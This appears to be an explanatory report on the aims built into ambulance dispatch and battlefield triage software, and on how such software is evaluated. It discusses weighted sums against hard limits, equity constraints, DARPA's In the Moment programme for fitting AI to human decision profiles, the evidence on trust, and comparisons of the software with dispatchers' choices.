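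The score could instead penalise only minutes beyond 15, so that the station at A is penalised for three minutes and the other two sites for none. Any weight above 0.78 then selects the site near A. But somebody has to know about the 15 minutes to write that formula, and adjusting the original weight would not have revealed it. Inferring the weight from past choices would not reveal it either. An analyst who saw the manager choose the site near A, and assumed a weighted sum, would conclude that $w$ is both above 0.59 and below 0.39, and would probably decide that the manager was inconsistent.

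Averages can hide the difference too. Suppose the service kept its one ambulance at A on five days out of nine and halfway to B on the other four. It would save 3.76 people on average, and the longest wait would average 14 minutes. That looks better than the site near A, which has the same longest wait but saves fewer people. But a caller in B would still wait 18 minutes on the days the ambulance was at A. Jagtenberg's thesis proposes sharing time between arrangements in this way to make a service fairer. This may well make it fairer over a year, but it doesn't meet a 15-minute limit that was meant to apply to every call.

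One drawback of hard limits is that they don't show what is lost by meeting them. The 15-minute limit reduces expected survivors by 2.35 for every eleven cardiac arrests, and it raises the chance of survival for the patient in B only from 1.6% to 4.0%. If the calls really were all cardiac arrests, most people who saw those figures would drop the limit. They might keep it if many of B's callers were in labour or badly injured, for reasons that a cardiac-arrest curve doesn't capture. Either way, whoever sets the limit ought to see the loss, which the software can calculate by solving the problem once with the limit and once without.

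A limit may also be impossible to meet. If the service had set the limit at eight minutes, none of the three sites would qualify. The software needs an instruction for that case, such as to come as close to the limit as it can and then save as many people as possible. Otherwise it may return no answer, or use a default that a programmer chose without asking anyone.

That instruction is an example of *strict priority order*. The software satisfies the first aim as well as it can and uses the second only to choose between options that tie on the first. The two-town service builds at A if survivors come first, and halfway between the towns if the longest wait comes first. There are no ties in either case, so the second aim has no effect.

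This matters for the statement of intent suggested earlier, which was to reach life-threatening calls as early as possible and "after that" to keep five ambulances free. Software that followed it literally would break into the reserve to save a single second, which nobody would intend. A better wording might treat all ambulances that would arrive within a minute of the nearest one as equally good, and choose among them by how well the remaining ambulances could cover other calls.

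Priority order works well when the first aim sorts options into a few broad groups. *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* describes a simulator that first matches the urgency of the call with suitable types of vehicle and then considers distance. Many vehicles are of a suitable type, so distance still affects many of the choices. But the groups can also be too broad. The Utrecht method puts arrival within 12 minutes first and coverage second. Several ambulances can often arrive in time, so most choices depend on coverage, and the patient who called gets less weight than the order of the aims suggests.

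### Town and country

The two towns also raise a question of fairness. Moving the station from A to the halfway point gives everybody the same wait, but loses about 4.4 lives in A and saves 0.11 in B, or 40 lives lost for each one saved. But if the station stays at A, the person in B has almost no chance of surviving, though they may pay the same taxes as everybody else.

Emergency services differ on whether to set the same response-time standard for urban and rural areas. According to Erkut and colleagues, the most common North American standards were to reach 90% of calls within nine minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. The Netherlands, as Jagtenberg notes, uses the same standard for town and country. Erkut and colleagues also report the objection that equal access in effect puts a higher value on lives in sparsely populated areas, where saving a life can cost far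 more. Most models in the field instead favour cities, because they maximise the number of people served.

As a compromise, Jagtenberg's thesis uses Bernoulli-Nash social welfare, a measure that multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. If anyone's benefit is close to zero, the whole product is too, so the measure discourages abandoning anybody. But if each caller's chance of survival is one factor, the two-town service still builds at A, because A's ten callers contribute ten factors and the caller in B contributes only one.

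A service can also set limits on unfairness and optimise within them. *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity* (McLay and Mayorga, 2013) takes this approach to choosing which ambulance to send to patients of different priority. It compares four equity constraints, two on fairness between patients and two on fairness between crews. The crew constraints matter because an allocator that always picks the most useful ambulance may work one crew much harder than the rest.

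Gupta, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, tested a hard limit in a far worse emergency. They simulated a magnitude 7.7 earthquake near Memphis, Tennessee, with 3,618 casualties in 201 zones and eight working hospitals. Sending ambulances by proximity left 79 zones with practically no service. Their model maximises the number of patients transported, weighted by chance of survival, but requires ambulances to serve at least 18% of the casualties in every zone, which left no zone without service.

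| | With floor | By proximity | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 29.4% | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Worst-served zone | 17.4% | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| Survival score per patient | 5.09 | 5.03 | 3.77 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that equity and efficiency are compatible, but they go too far in claiming that the floor improves survival. A hard limit removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable score on the same objective. The model beats the proximity rule because only the model optimises. Measuring the floor's effect would require running the model without it, which the comparison above doesn't include. The figures do show that a service that now dispatches by proximity could gain a floor by switching to the model, without doing worse on the other two measures.

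The results also show that service can fall below the floor set in a model. The plan guarantees 18%, but in 20 repeated simulations the worst-served zone received 16.4% on average. The number of zones with less than 20% service rose slightly, from 95 to 100, with almost all of these at or near the floor. The model improved service in the zones that had none, but service in the worst-served zones remained low.

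### Keeping vehicles back

An allocator that plans ahead sometimes keeps the nearest ambulance in reserve and sends another. How often it should do so depends on the measure it uses. Suppose ambulance X is six minutes from a cardiac arrest and ambulance Y is eight minutes away. X is also the only ambulance near a district where, with probability $p$, somebody else will have a cardiac arrest before another crew is free. That second patient will wait five minutes if X is still there and 15 if it isn't. (The numbers are invented.)

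| Measure | Cost of sending Y now | Expected gain later | Send Y if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 2 min | $10p$ min | $p$ is above 20% |
| Survival (Valenzuela curve) | 7.5 points | $24.4p$ points | $p$ is above 31% |
| Arrival within 12 minutes | nothing | $p$ of a call | $p$ is above zero |

By the last measure, even a tiny chance of a second call justifies making the first patient wait, which is a small example of the Utrecht result. It also means that "we keep some ambulances back" is too vague to be a specification, since three people could agree on it and build three quite different allocators.

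The Utrecht simulation treated every patient as equally urgent, which makes holding ambulances in reserve look worse than it needs to. With different priorities, an allocator can make the less urgent patients wait instead. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* describes an optimised policy that ended up doing this. It passed over the nearest suitable ambulance in only about 5% to 9% of cases for patients classified as high-risk, while distance mattered less for those classified as low-risk. That seems much closer to what a dispatcher would do, but it relies heavily on correct classification. A seriously ill patient whom the call-taker has marked as low-risk can be left waiting while a closer ambulance is held for someone else.

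Sending two ambulances to one patient protects against one of them getting stuck in traffic, but it leaves one fewer for the next call. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* points out that a rule that simply adds the second-best ambulance may commit that ambulance for little improvement. For instance, if both would take the same blocked road, the second doesn't help the patient.

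A system can also plan ahead in some situations and use a much cruder criterion in others. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* compares its own measure of preparedness with several earlier methods. In at least three of these set-ups, the allocator uses a sophisticated rule to choose among free ambulances, but when calls are queueing, it sends the next free ambulance to the oldest call. The sophisticated rule therefore doesn't apply during a shortage, when operators are likely to care most about its aims. Anyone judging such a system should check what happens to each aim when no ambulances are free.

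### Policies that accept a list of preferences

So far, each change of aim has meant changing the formula and solving the problem again. With a learned policy, that could mean retraining. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *ASTER*, trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input. It sends resources to parts of a city where it expects emergencies, before they happen. For each possible action, a neural network estimates four future rewards instead of one. They cover correct predictions, avoiding false alarms, short distances and acting early. The policy multiplies these estimates by a list of four preferences and takes the action with the highest total:

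$$a = \arg\max_a \; \omega^\top Q(s, a, \omega)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $Q$ the four estimates and $\omega$ the preferences. In principle, a service could enter a different $\omega$ for a flood than for a routine day, or change it during a mission.

Chen and colleagues tested the policy on records of emergency medical calls in New York from 2011, divided into 231 postal areas and half-hour steps. It had a resource in the right place for 28% of events, against 25% for the best of nine other methods. False alarms made up 16% of its placements, compared with 4% to 6% for some older forecasting methods, which caught fewer events. It also held more in reserve than a comparison method that tended to use up everything at the start. These results show that the policy forecasts well and uses its resources carefully, but not whether any dispatcher would recognise the preferences as their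 own.

Chen and colleagues also tried to infer preferences that the policy had not been given. They hid one of two preferences, caring only about accuracy or only about acting early, and report that the policy identified each closely. This was an easy test, because nobody who runs an emergency service cares about only one thing. The method may struggle with mixed preferences, because it chooses the $\omega$ that maximises the total weighted reward. If the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, this puts all the weight on the largest reward, unless there is an exact tie. Someone who cares 60% about accuracy and 40% about speed would then appear to care about only one of them.

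Anyone considering buying a policy like this should check which aims its reward formula includes and how the developers scaled them. The formula in *ASTER* has four coefficients of its own, which the developers set to balance the same four aims that the operator's preferences cover. An operator who enters equal preferences is therefore giving equal weight to quantities the developers have already scaled. Survival isn't one of the four aims, so an operator can't give it any weight.

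The policy still chooses by a weighted sum, so even with accurate estimates for the three station sites, and with survivors and longest wait as its rewards, no list of preferences would make it choose the site near A. A service that wants to guarantee a maximum wait would have to add it as a hard limit, alongside *ASTER*'s existing limit against allocating more resources than are free.

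## Fitting an allocator to a person's triage judgement

A list of preferences helps only if someone can say what should be on it, and experienced medics often disagree about what should be on a list for *triage*, the sorting of casualties by who gets treatment first. If a medic has three casualties, one close to death and two less badly hurt, one expert might start with the dying soldier, while another might start with the other two because both would probably live. If nobody can show that either expert is mistaken, developers have no agreed answer to use when training or testing an allocator.

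One way round this is to fit the allocator to a particular person or group. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme to try this run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The idea came from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Developers accept the line their software draws if it falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment applies the same test to decisions.

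DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment*, gives two examples of what the agency hoped for. In one, soldiers with little medical training get software modelled on a group of trusted triage experts. In the other, the senior surgeon commanding a field hospital tunes the software to their own judgement before using it, because the surgeon would have to answer for its decisions. In both, the software acts alone. The call excluded methods that need a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions.

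DARPA argues that fixed weights suit driving better than war. The rules of the road hardly change from day to day, so a car maker can set the risk values in advance, but a commander's intent may change during a single operation.

### From answers to a profile

The programme describes people by *decision-maker attributes*, which are measured tendencies in how they make hard choices. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two below, which the early studies used. The other four come from a later evaluation in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

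| Attribute | What someone with a strong tendency does |
|---|---|
| Lives saved | Treats several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient if more will survive |
| Quality of life | Favours patients who are likely to recover good function |
| Merit | Gives weight to whether patients are morally responsible for what happened |
| Affiliation | Favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
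| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when treating somebody is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for others |

Researchers measure an attribute by putting a person through a scenario and pausing it at certain points to ask for a decision. One question shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. The researchers score each answer for the attribute and build a profile from a series of answers.

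Cohn and colleagues keep the whole spread of a person's scores in the profile because an average can hide large differences. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A medic who scores 0.5 on every question has the same average as one who scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest, though the two may never make the same choice. The researchers place a small hump over each score and add the humps together, which turns a handful of answers into a smooth curve. With few answers, the curve's shape depends a good deal on the width chosen for the humps. The researchers' early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, more than they could ask.

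All this assumes that the attributes are fairly stable. Cohn and colleagues argue that a medic who first treats the patients with the best chances, and turns to the critical ones once enough people are safe, has kept the same underlying preference. That is plausible, but if every change of behaviour can count as the same preference in new circumstances, it's hard to see what would show that a preference had changed. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the model that best fits a person's moral choices changes over time. Some people only work out how they want to decide while answering the questions.

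They also report that many people interviewed about allocating kidneys used rules with thresholds, which a weighted sum can't represent. A medic may have a similar rule, such as never leaving a patient who will die within five minutes, and otherwise saving as many as possible. A score for "lives saved" would place this medic somewhere in the middle of the scale and lose the rule.

### Steering the software to a profile

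The simplest way to make a language model follow a profile is to describe the attribute in its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing models steered in this way. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without special instructions, the small model Mistral-7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When told to give weight to what people morally deserve, it chose to treat the other person first and cited "moral merit".

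Ravichandran and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on triage questions covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and keeping to protocol. For each attribute, the models had to choose the answer that suited a person with a strong tendency and the one that suited a person with a weak tendency. Models without a profile averaged about 50%, the score expected if a model gives both people the same answer. Models with a profile averaged between 66% and 75%, and a specialised model trained to judge human values reached 83%. Newer models may well do better. The risk aversion results are all consistent with a test of only 16 answers, in which one answer changes the score by six points.

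Kitware, the company behind *ALIGN*, later gave the language model a smaller job. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model now rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a separate formula picks the option closest to the person's profile. With invented ratings for "lives saved" and a profile of 0.6, it would work like this:

| Option | Rating | Distance from 0.6 |
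|---|---|---|
| Treat the dying patient | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Divide the time among all three | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Treat the two less injured patients | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The software divides the time. This formula can choose a middle option, whereas a weighted sum can miss one, as it did with the station site near town A. But if 0.6 is an average of past choices, it may not describe anything the medic wants. A medic can average about 0.6 by treating the two less injured patients in most cases and the dying patient in the others. This medic may think that dividing the time is the worst choice, since it could lose all three patients, yet the software would choose it every time.

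*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's other kind of software, which makes decisions by comparing new cases with stored ones. In training, the software lists the possible decisions in each past case, estimates their consequences by simulation and statistical reasoning, and stores them with the attribute level of the person who would choose them. It also learns which features matter most when comparing cases. For each possible decision in a new case, it finds the most similar stored decisions and averages their attribute levels. It then picks the decision whose average is closest to the target, which is much like the last step in Kitware's software.

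Mainali and colleagues compared this case-based method with two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on 1,000 questions about choosing health insurance. The aim was to match the choices of three invented people with low, medium and high risk tolerance. The methods did about equally well, though the case-based one was slightly better for the person with medium tolerance. The test shows that developers can steer both kinds of software, but it doesn't show that either can match a real person.

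The language models in that comparison used a voting method from earlier work on triage. The software prompts the model five times to answer as the target person and five times as people with different profiles. Each answer in the first group adds a point to the option it picks, and each answer in the second subtracts one. This brings out what is distinctive about the target, but it could go badly wrong where everybody ought to agree. Suppose a patient with a severed artery should come first under any profile. The model picks this patient four times and another patient once when answering as the target, but picks the first patient all five times when answering as the others. The patient with the severed artery then scores $4 - 5 = -1$ and the other patient scores 1, so the software puts the wrong person first. A developer could prevent this by using the vote only for questions where the profiles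 lead to different answers, and leaving the rest to protocol.

### Scoring the match

An *alignment score* measures how closely an allocator's choices match those of a given person or group. DARPA suggested a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match) and left the formula to the researchers. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how different two distributions are.

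With only two options to choose from, the calculation is short. Say a medic picks the first option 80% of the time and the software picks it 50% of the time. Averaging the two gives a mixture in which the first option has 65% and the second 35%. The divergence is the average of how far each side lies from this mixture:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

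Here $p_i$ is the medic's share for option $i$, $q_i$ the software's share and $m_i$ the mixture's. For the medic the sum is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.65} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.35} \approx 0.078$$

and for the software it is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.65} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.35} \approx 0.068$$

Adding half of each gives about 0.073 bits. Identical shares would give 0, and two deciders who never chose the same option would give 1. The same method works for a smooth profile, using many narrow slices of the curve instead of the two options.

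An alignment score of 0.7 or 0.9 means little until the developer explains the formula and what an unfitted system would score. If the score is one minus the divergence, the software above gets 0.93, though it is no better than a coin toss at reproducing the medic's preference. Software with the opposite preference, which picks the first option only 20% of the time, has a divergence of 0.28 and still scores 0.72.

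The divergence also ignores which choice belongs to which case. Suppose that in ten cases the medic picks option A in all but the first two, and the software picks it in all but the last two. Each picks it 80% of the time, so the divergence is zero, but they disagree in four of the ten cases.

### Whether a closer match earns more trust

The programme's main question was whether people would trust software more, and be more willing to delegate decisions to it, if it decided as they would. Cohn and colleagues describe three studies over 12 months. The first was only a test of the measurements. Ten people, some of them medical professionals, answered questions in three scenarios, and their answers formed clusters that the researchers took to be different styles of deciding. With so few people, the clusters at most justify further study.

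A small internal test then compared ways of describing the target. When the target was a single number, scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, even for software whose choices the researchers had designed to match perfectly. Using a whole profile as the target spread the scores out, so the researchers kept the profiles.

The second study was the first proper test of trust. Its 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, worked through scenarios in text and virtual reality. They then reviewed decisions made by unnamed decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. The alignment score didn't significantly predict trust for either lives saved or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues blamed the small number of questions, about 12 per attribute, and scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. These explanations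 are reasonable, but it's also possible that the link was weak or absent.

For the third study, the researchers cut each scenario to six questions, displayed an estimate of each patient's injury severity, and showed participants the options the software had rejected as well as the one it chose. They also changed how they built profiles from few answers. This time, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate for lives saved, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is impossible to say which one made the difference. The improvement probably didn't come from gathering more answers, since participants had fewer questions.

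Cohn and colleagues then developed a scoring method that used a larger group's answers, instead of experts' fixed scores, to estimate which attribute level usually goes with each choice. When they applied it to the data from the third study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method is sensible because experts' fixed scores may not reflect what people mean by their choices. But the researchers developed it after the old score had failed for quality of life, and tested it on the same answers. If they had tried enough scoring methods, one might have worked by chance. The result for quality of life needed confirming with new participants.

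McVay and colleagues did use new participants in their evaluation, but they tested the other four attributes in the table. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then presented decisions by software fitted closely to that person, software fitted to a very different profile, and a baseline with no profile. Alignment correlated with trust, at 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several.

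Both correlations are statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA had asked for a correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. It specified a different type of correlation, so the comparison is rough, but the results seem to fall short of both targets.

The other main result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the fitted software and the baseline, they chose the fitted software 85% of the time, exactly the figure DARPA had set for the second phase. The two results are compatible because a trust rating also reflects how trusting a person is in general and how they use the scale. A direct comparison removes most of those effects, so even a slight preference can produce a large majority.

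Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%, but DARPA's own table describes it as a preference over the baseline software. By DARPA's description, a medic who would rather decide alone, but has to pick one of two programs, can still count toward the 85%.

Some evidence suggests that the attributes apply beyond multiple-choice questions. McVay and colleagues report that attribute scores predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated patients, but their summary doesn't give effect sizes. In October 2025, British researchers ran trials with the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes the set-up but gives no results.

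### When people can keep the decision

An experiment at Arizona State University let people choose between their own selection of patients and a collaborator's, a choice the 85% figure does not cover. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, asked 132 participants, mostly recruited from a university, to choose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic. Each patient was worth points for profit, for the clinic's relationship with patients and for severity of illness. Participants had to get as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least ten points above the profit total. They then saw the totals achieved by a collaborator, described as either a person or a program, and could keep their own selection or switch to the collaborator's.

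Of the 66 participants whose collaborator shared the set goals, 39 switched, compared with none of the 66 whose collaborator was misaligned. Shared goals may not explain this difference. The misaligned collaborators had broken the ten-point rule, which carried a heavy penalty, so participants may have rejected their selections simply because those selections scored badly. We therefore can't infer from this result how people respond to a competent colleague with different values.

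Of the 39 who switched, 24 thought the collaborator was a person and 15 thought it was a program. Lee found no significant difference, but the test left out those who didn't switch. If each group had 33 people, 73% accepted the aligned person's selection and 45% accepted the aligned program's, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies and in the British trials didn't know they were judging software. Hiding this is a fair way to isolate the effect of the decisions, but medics who know that a machine is deciding may be less willing to delegate than the ratings suggest.

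Lee also found that 38 participants put severity of illness ahead of the goals they had been given, and several said severity should always come first in health care. A collaborator that followed the official goals perfectly was therefore misaligned with more than a quarter of the people it was supposed to help.

### Trust and the quality of care

Even a strong link between alignment and trust wouldn't show that patients do better. If a medic tends to miss internal bleeding, software fitted to that medic's answers may miss it too, and the medic will find its choices sensible. The third study in Cohn and colleagues' series partly avoided this problem by showing estimates of injury severity on the screen, so that people could concentrate on the trade-off. In the field, much of the difficulty is working out how badly hurt somebody is, and copying a person's values doesn't help with that.

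*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and colleagues, 2024) measured trust and performance separately. In two experiments, 54 people searched a town for threats with advice from a robot. One version of the robot learned each person's priorities and adopted them. When the robot started with a good estimate of what people wanted, personalising it further brought no clear benefit. When it started without one, adopting the person's priorities raised trust and made people think the team was doing better, but measured performance stayed the same. The task wasn't medical, but the result is a reason not to use trust as a proxy for performance.

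*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should depend on how accurate the software's beliefs are and what it can do, as well as on shared values. An allocator with slightly different priorities from the medic's, but a much better estimate of who is bleeding internally, may be the better choice even though an alignment score alone would rank it lower. The paper also argues that trusting a system with whatever problem comes up requires near-perfect alignment, which is a much higher bar than beating a baseline.

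An allocator that closely matches a person's triage judgement may make errors harder to catch, because people have less reason to check choices that look like their own. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that a well-aligned system should sometimes counter that trust. By that standard, it could be a bad result if people delegate more decisions to the allocator.

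People may also delegate differently from how they say they would. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording what a person hands over, inspects and takes back during a task. Someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly when something goes wrong may be supervising better than someone who delegates little and checks none of it. In the Moment's ratings can't capture this difference, and software that acts alone gives the first person no chance to step in.

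Keswani and colleagues give a different reason for fitting software to people. They asked 150 Americans to imagine three equally accurate kinds of AI that differed in how they reasoned and in whether they could accurately explain their reasoning. For certain decisions, including medical allocation and military targeting, most preferred the kind that reasons like a thoughtful person and can explain how it reached its answer. This is a good reason to build such systems where accuracy is equal, but in triage the buyer usually still has to establish that it is.

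### Preferences that software should not copy

Some attributes raise a legal problem that measuring them more accurately would make worse. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces on land, forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinion and similar criteria. It allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treatment first. An allocator that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could break this rule whenever a stranger's injuries were more urgent. The merit attribute raises the same problem. Dstl's example is whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, and under Article 12 a wounded enemy's part in the attack isn't a medical reason.

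Not all of the programme's questions ask people to ignore urgency. Dstl describes the affiliation question as a choice between patients with comparable injuries, so urgency can't settle it. Lawyers might argue about whether unit membership may break such a tie, but if the other patient is an enemy prisoner, the ban on distinctions by nationality seems to rule it out. A tendency measured on ties can also easily carry over to other cases, as the thief example shows, where the software passed over the more seriously injured man.

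A service might measure such a preference without endorsing it, for example to learn that some of its medics favour their own unit and train them differently. But the evaluation with 64 staff went beyond measurement by fitting software to people's actual profiles, including affiliation and merit, and counting their approval as success.

Medics seem to accept some differences between themselves and the colleagues they delegate to, but not others. Keswani and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership, however, were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his or her own group. Keswani and colleagues suggest that software should likewise allow limited variation in some attributes and none in others.

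Designers should separate the attributes that can vary between people from those that should be fixed before they fit an allocator. Willingness to search for more casualties can vary between medics. Equal treatment regardless of unit or blame should be a limit that no individual's profile can change. Quality of life is harder to classify. Cohn and colleagues warn that a strong preference for it could push patients with severe disabilities down the list, so medical and legal authorities should decide how to treat it, rather than whoever is on duty.

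Wiggins (2026) describes a conflict in military medicine between a patient's survival and the military objective, and says that battlefield triage gives more weight to the objective than civilian practice does. An army may therefore instruct its medics to favour patients who can soon return to duty. That instruction would be an institutional order, open to legal challenge. It should appear in the written criteria, because nobody has to defend it if it enters through the profiles of individual medics.

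### The programme's answer and its move to cybersecurity

DARPA anticipated part of this criticism and, from the start, set aside one of In the Moment's four strands of work for policy, law and ethics. Cohn and colleagues say that personal profiles should complement military doctrine without overriding it, and they acknowledge that personalised software could amplify one person's biases and make it harder to say who is accountable. One of their systems looked up official triage guidance before answering. That is useful, but a language model can be given a rule and still produce an answer that breaks it, so guidance is not a substitute for a hard limit.

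They could also reply that somebody's priorities will end up in the software anyway. A fixed formula contains its developers' values, and a commander who must answer for the results may reasonably prefer his or her own. This is a good argument for letting commanders adjust what is legitimately theirs to decide, but a much weaker one for copying everything their answers reveal. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, write that evaluators need to establish whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted", but the published results mostly concern trust.

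DARPA had planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events in the second phase. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 extends the work to cybersecurity instead. Network defenders must also balance conflicting aims, which are keeping data secret, keeping it unaltered and keeping systems available. During an attack on a hospital's network, for example, disconnecting a server may protect patient records but leave doctors unable to read them. Kitware's software now also predicts which attributes matter in a given decision, so it can weigh several at once.

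Cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulties of triage, since an organisation is entitled to decide how much downtime it will accept to protect its data. After an attack, it can count the hours of lost service and the stolen records, which would make it easier to check whether a well-matched system also defends the network well. But the evidence on trust comes from people judging medical decisions, and network defenders may care about different things. The second phase still aims to let software act alone, which is hard to reconcile with Kitware's assurance that its AI supports human judgement "rather than overriding it".

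## Comparing the allocator's choices with operators' choices before use

A service can compare an allocator's choices with those of the service's own operators before any patient depends on the software, whether it works from a formula or from a medic's profile. The comparison can use old incidents, live incidents in which nobody sees the software's choice, or invented cases.

### Replaying old incidents

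For each past decision, an analyst reconstructs which calls were waiting, which vehicles were free or about to be free, and the estimated driving times when the dispatcher chose. The analyst then runs the allocator on that situation and records its choice and its score for every option, which helps to explain disagreements later. The comparison also includes decisions to hold a vehicle back, though a log of dispatches may not show them.

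The reconstruction has to leave out anything the dispatcher couldn't have known. Emergency records often mix facts from the call with facts added later, such as the crew's diagnosis. An allocator given the diagnosis will appear to make better choices than it will in service.

Travel times cause the same problem. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* simulates an incident in Hong Kong at 18:29 on 30 January 2025. At dispatch, the forecast travel time was 712 seconds from the first depot and 802 from the second. In changing traffic, the simulated trips took 932 and 792 seconds. A dispatcher who chose the first depot would have been right on the information available, but a replay that used the final times would count the choice as a mistake.

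The analyst should also take every incident from a period, or a random sample of them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026) compared software with triage nurses on the 657 of 73,236 emergency visits that had complete audio recordings and data. The best software did better than the nurses, but the paper reports extreme selection bias and few seriously ill patients, and rules out immediate clinical use.

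The next step is less obvious when the dispatcher and the allocator disagree. Suppose the dispatcher sent ambulance A and the allocator would have sent B. The analyst can return to the recorded situation before the next decision, which compares single choices fairly but hides cumulative effects, such as gradually emptying the north of the region. Or the analyst can let the allocator's choice stand, but then someone has to simulate where every vehicle would have been from then on. New York's fire department is working on a simulation that could help. Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026) describes a five-year project, begun in 2025, to build a "digital shadow" of the city's emergency medical operations and test changes on it before putting them into practice.

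### Silent running beside live operators

In silent running, the allocator makes choices from live data while operators work as usual without seeing the allocator's choices. This exposes problems that don't show up in tidied archive data, such as a vehicle status that arrives a minute late or a field that call-takers leave blank on busy nights. The software has to store each choice before the operator acts, because otherwise the operator's decision may appear in the data and influence the allocator's choice.

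Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, built a silent comparison into a randomised trial in two Swedish regions. When an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected those patients on the screen and software ranked them by risk. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the software showed the dispatcher the highest-ranked patient. In the rest, it stored the ranking without showing it.

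In the 585 hidden comparisons, the ambulance went to the software's top patient 54.0% of the time. With an average of 2.2 patients per case, picking at random would have matched the software a little under half the time. The disagreement was mainly about medical need, because dispatchers had already removed cases in which the choice should depend on geography or danger at the scene.

This doesn't show whether the dispatchers or the software chose better. The software's risk score combined four predictions, including transport with lights and sirens and admission to hospital, and dispatchers may have had a different idea of need. Spangler and colleagues therefore judged both by a third measure, the National Early Warning Score, which is calculated from the crew's first readings of the patient's vital signs. Without help, dispatchers chose the patient with the worst score in 62.5% of cases,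 with ties counted as correct. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, and an analysis of the other half of the trial found that always following the software would have achieved about 72%. A service that treated its dispatchers' choices as the right answers would have rejected software that was better at identifying the patient with the worst vital signs.

The third measure is itself a proxy. A patient in severe pain from a broken hip can have fairly normal vital signs, and a dispatcher who sends the ambulance to that patient first hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

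Published comparisons of this kind are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies from January 2021 to August 2026 that met its criteria. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data. Good results from another region are therefore a weak reason to skip a local test.

Software that runs silently still processes real people's information. The Swedish researchers wrote to patients afterwards and let them withdraw, which removed 250 of the trial's 1,495 otherwise usable cases. In Seattle, by contrast, AI analysed medical calls for more than two years without callers' knowledge (Beekman, 2026, *Report finds Seattle 911 calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*).

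### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose a service replays 1,000 incidents and finds that the allocator and its dispatchers made the same choice in 900. These figures are invented, but high agreement is likely wherever most calls are routine.

| Type of incident | Incidents | Same choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one sensible vehicle | 800 | 796 | 99.5% |
| Two vehicles about equally good | 150 | 92 | 61% |
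| Aims conflict | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

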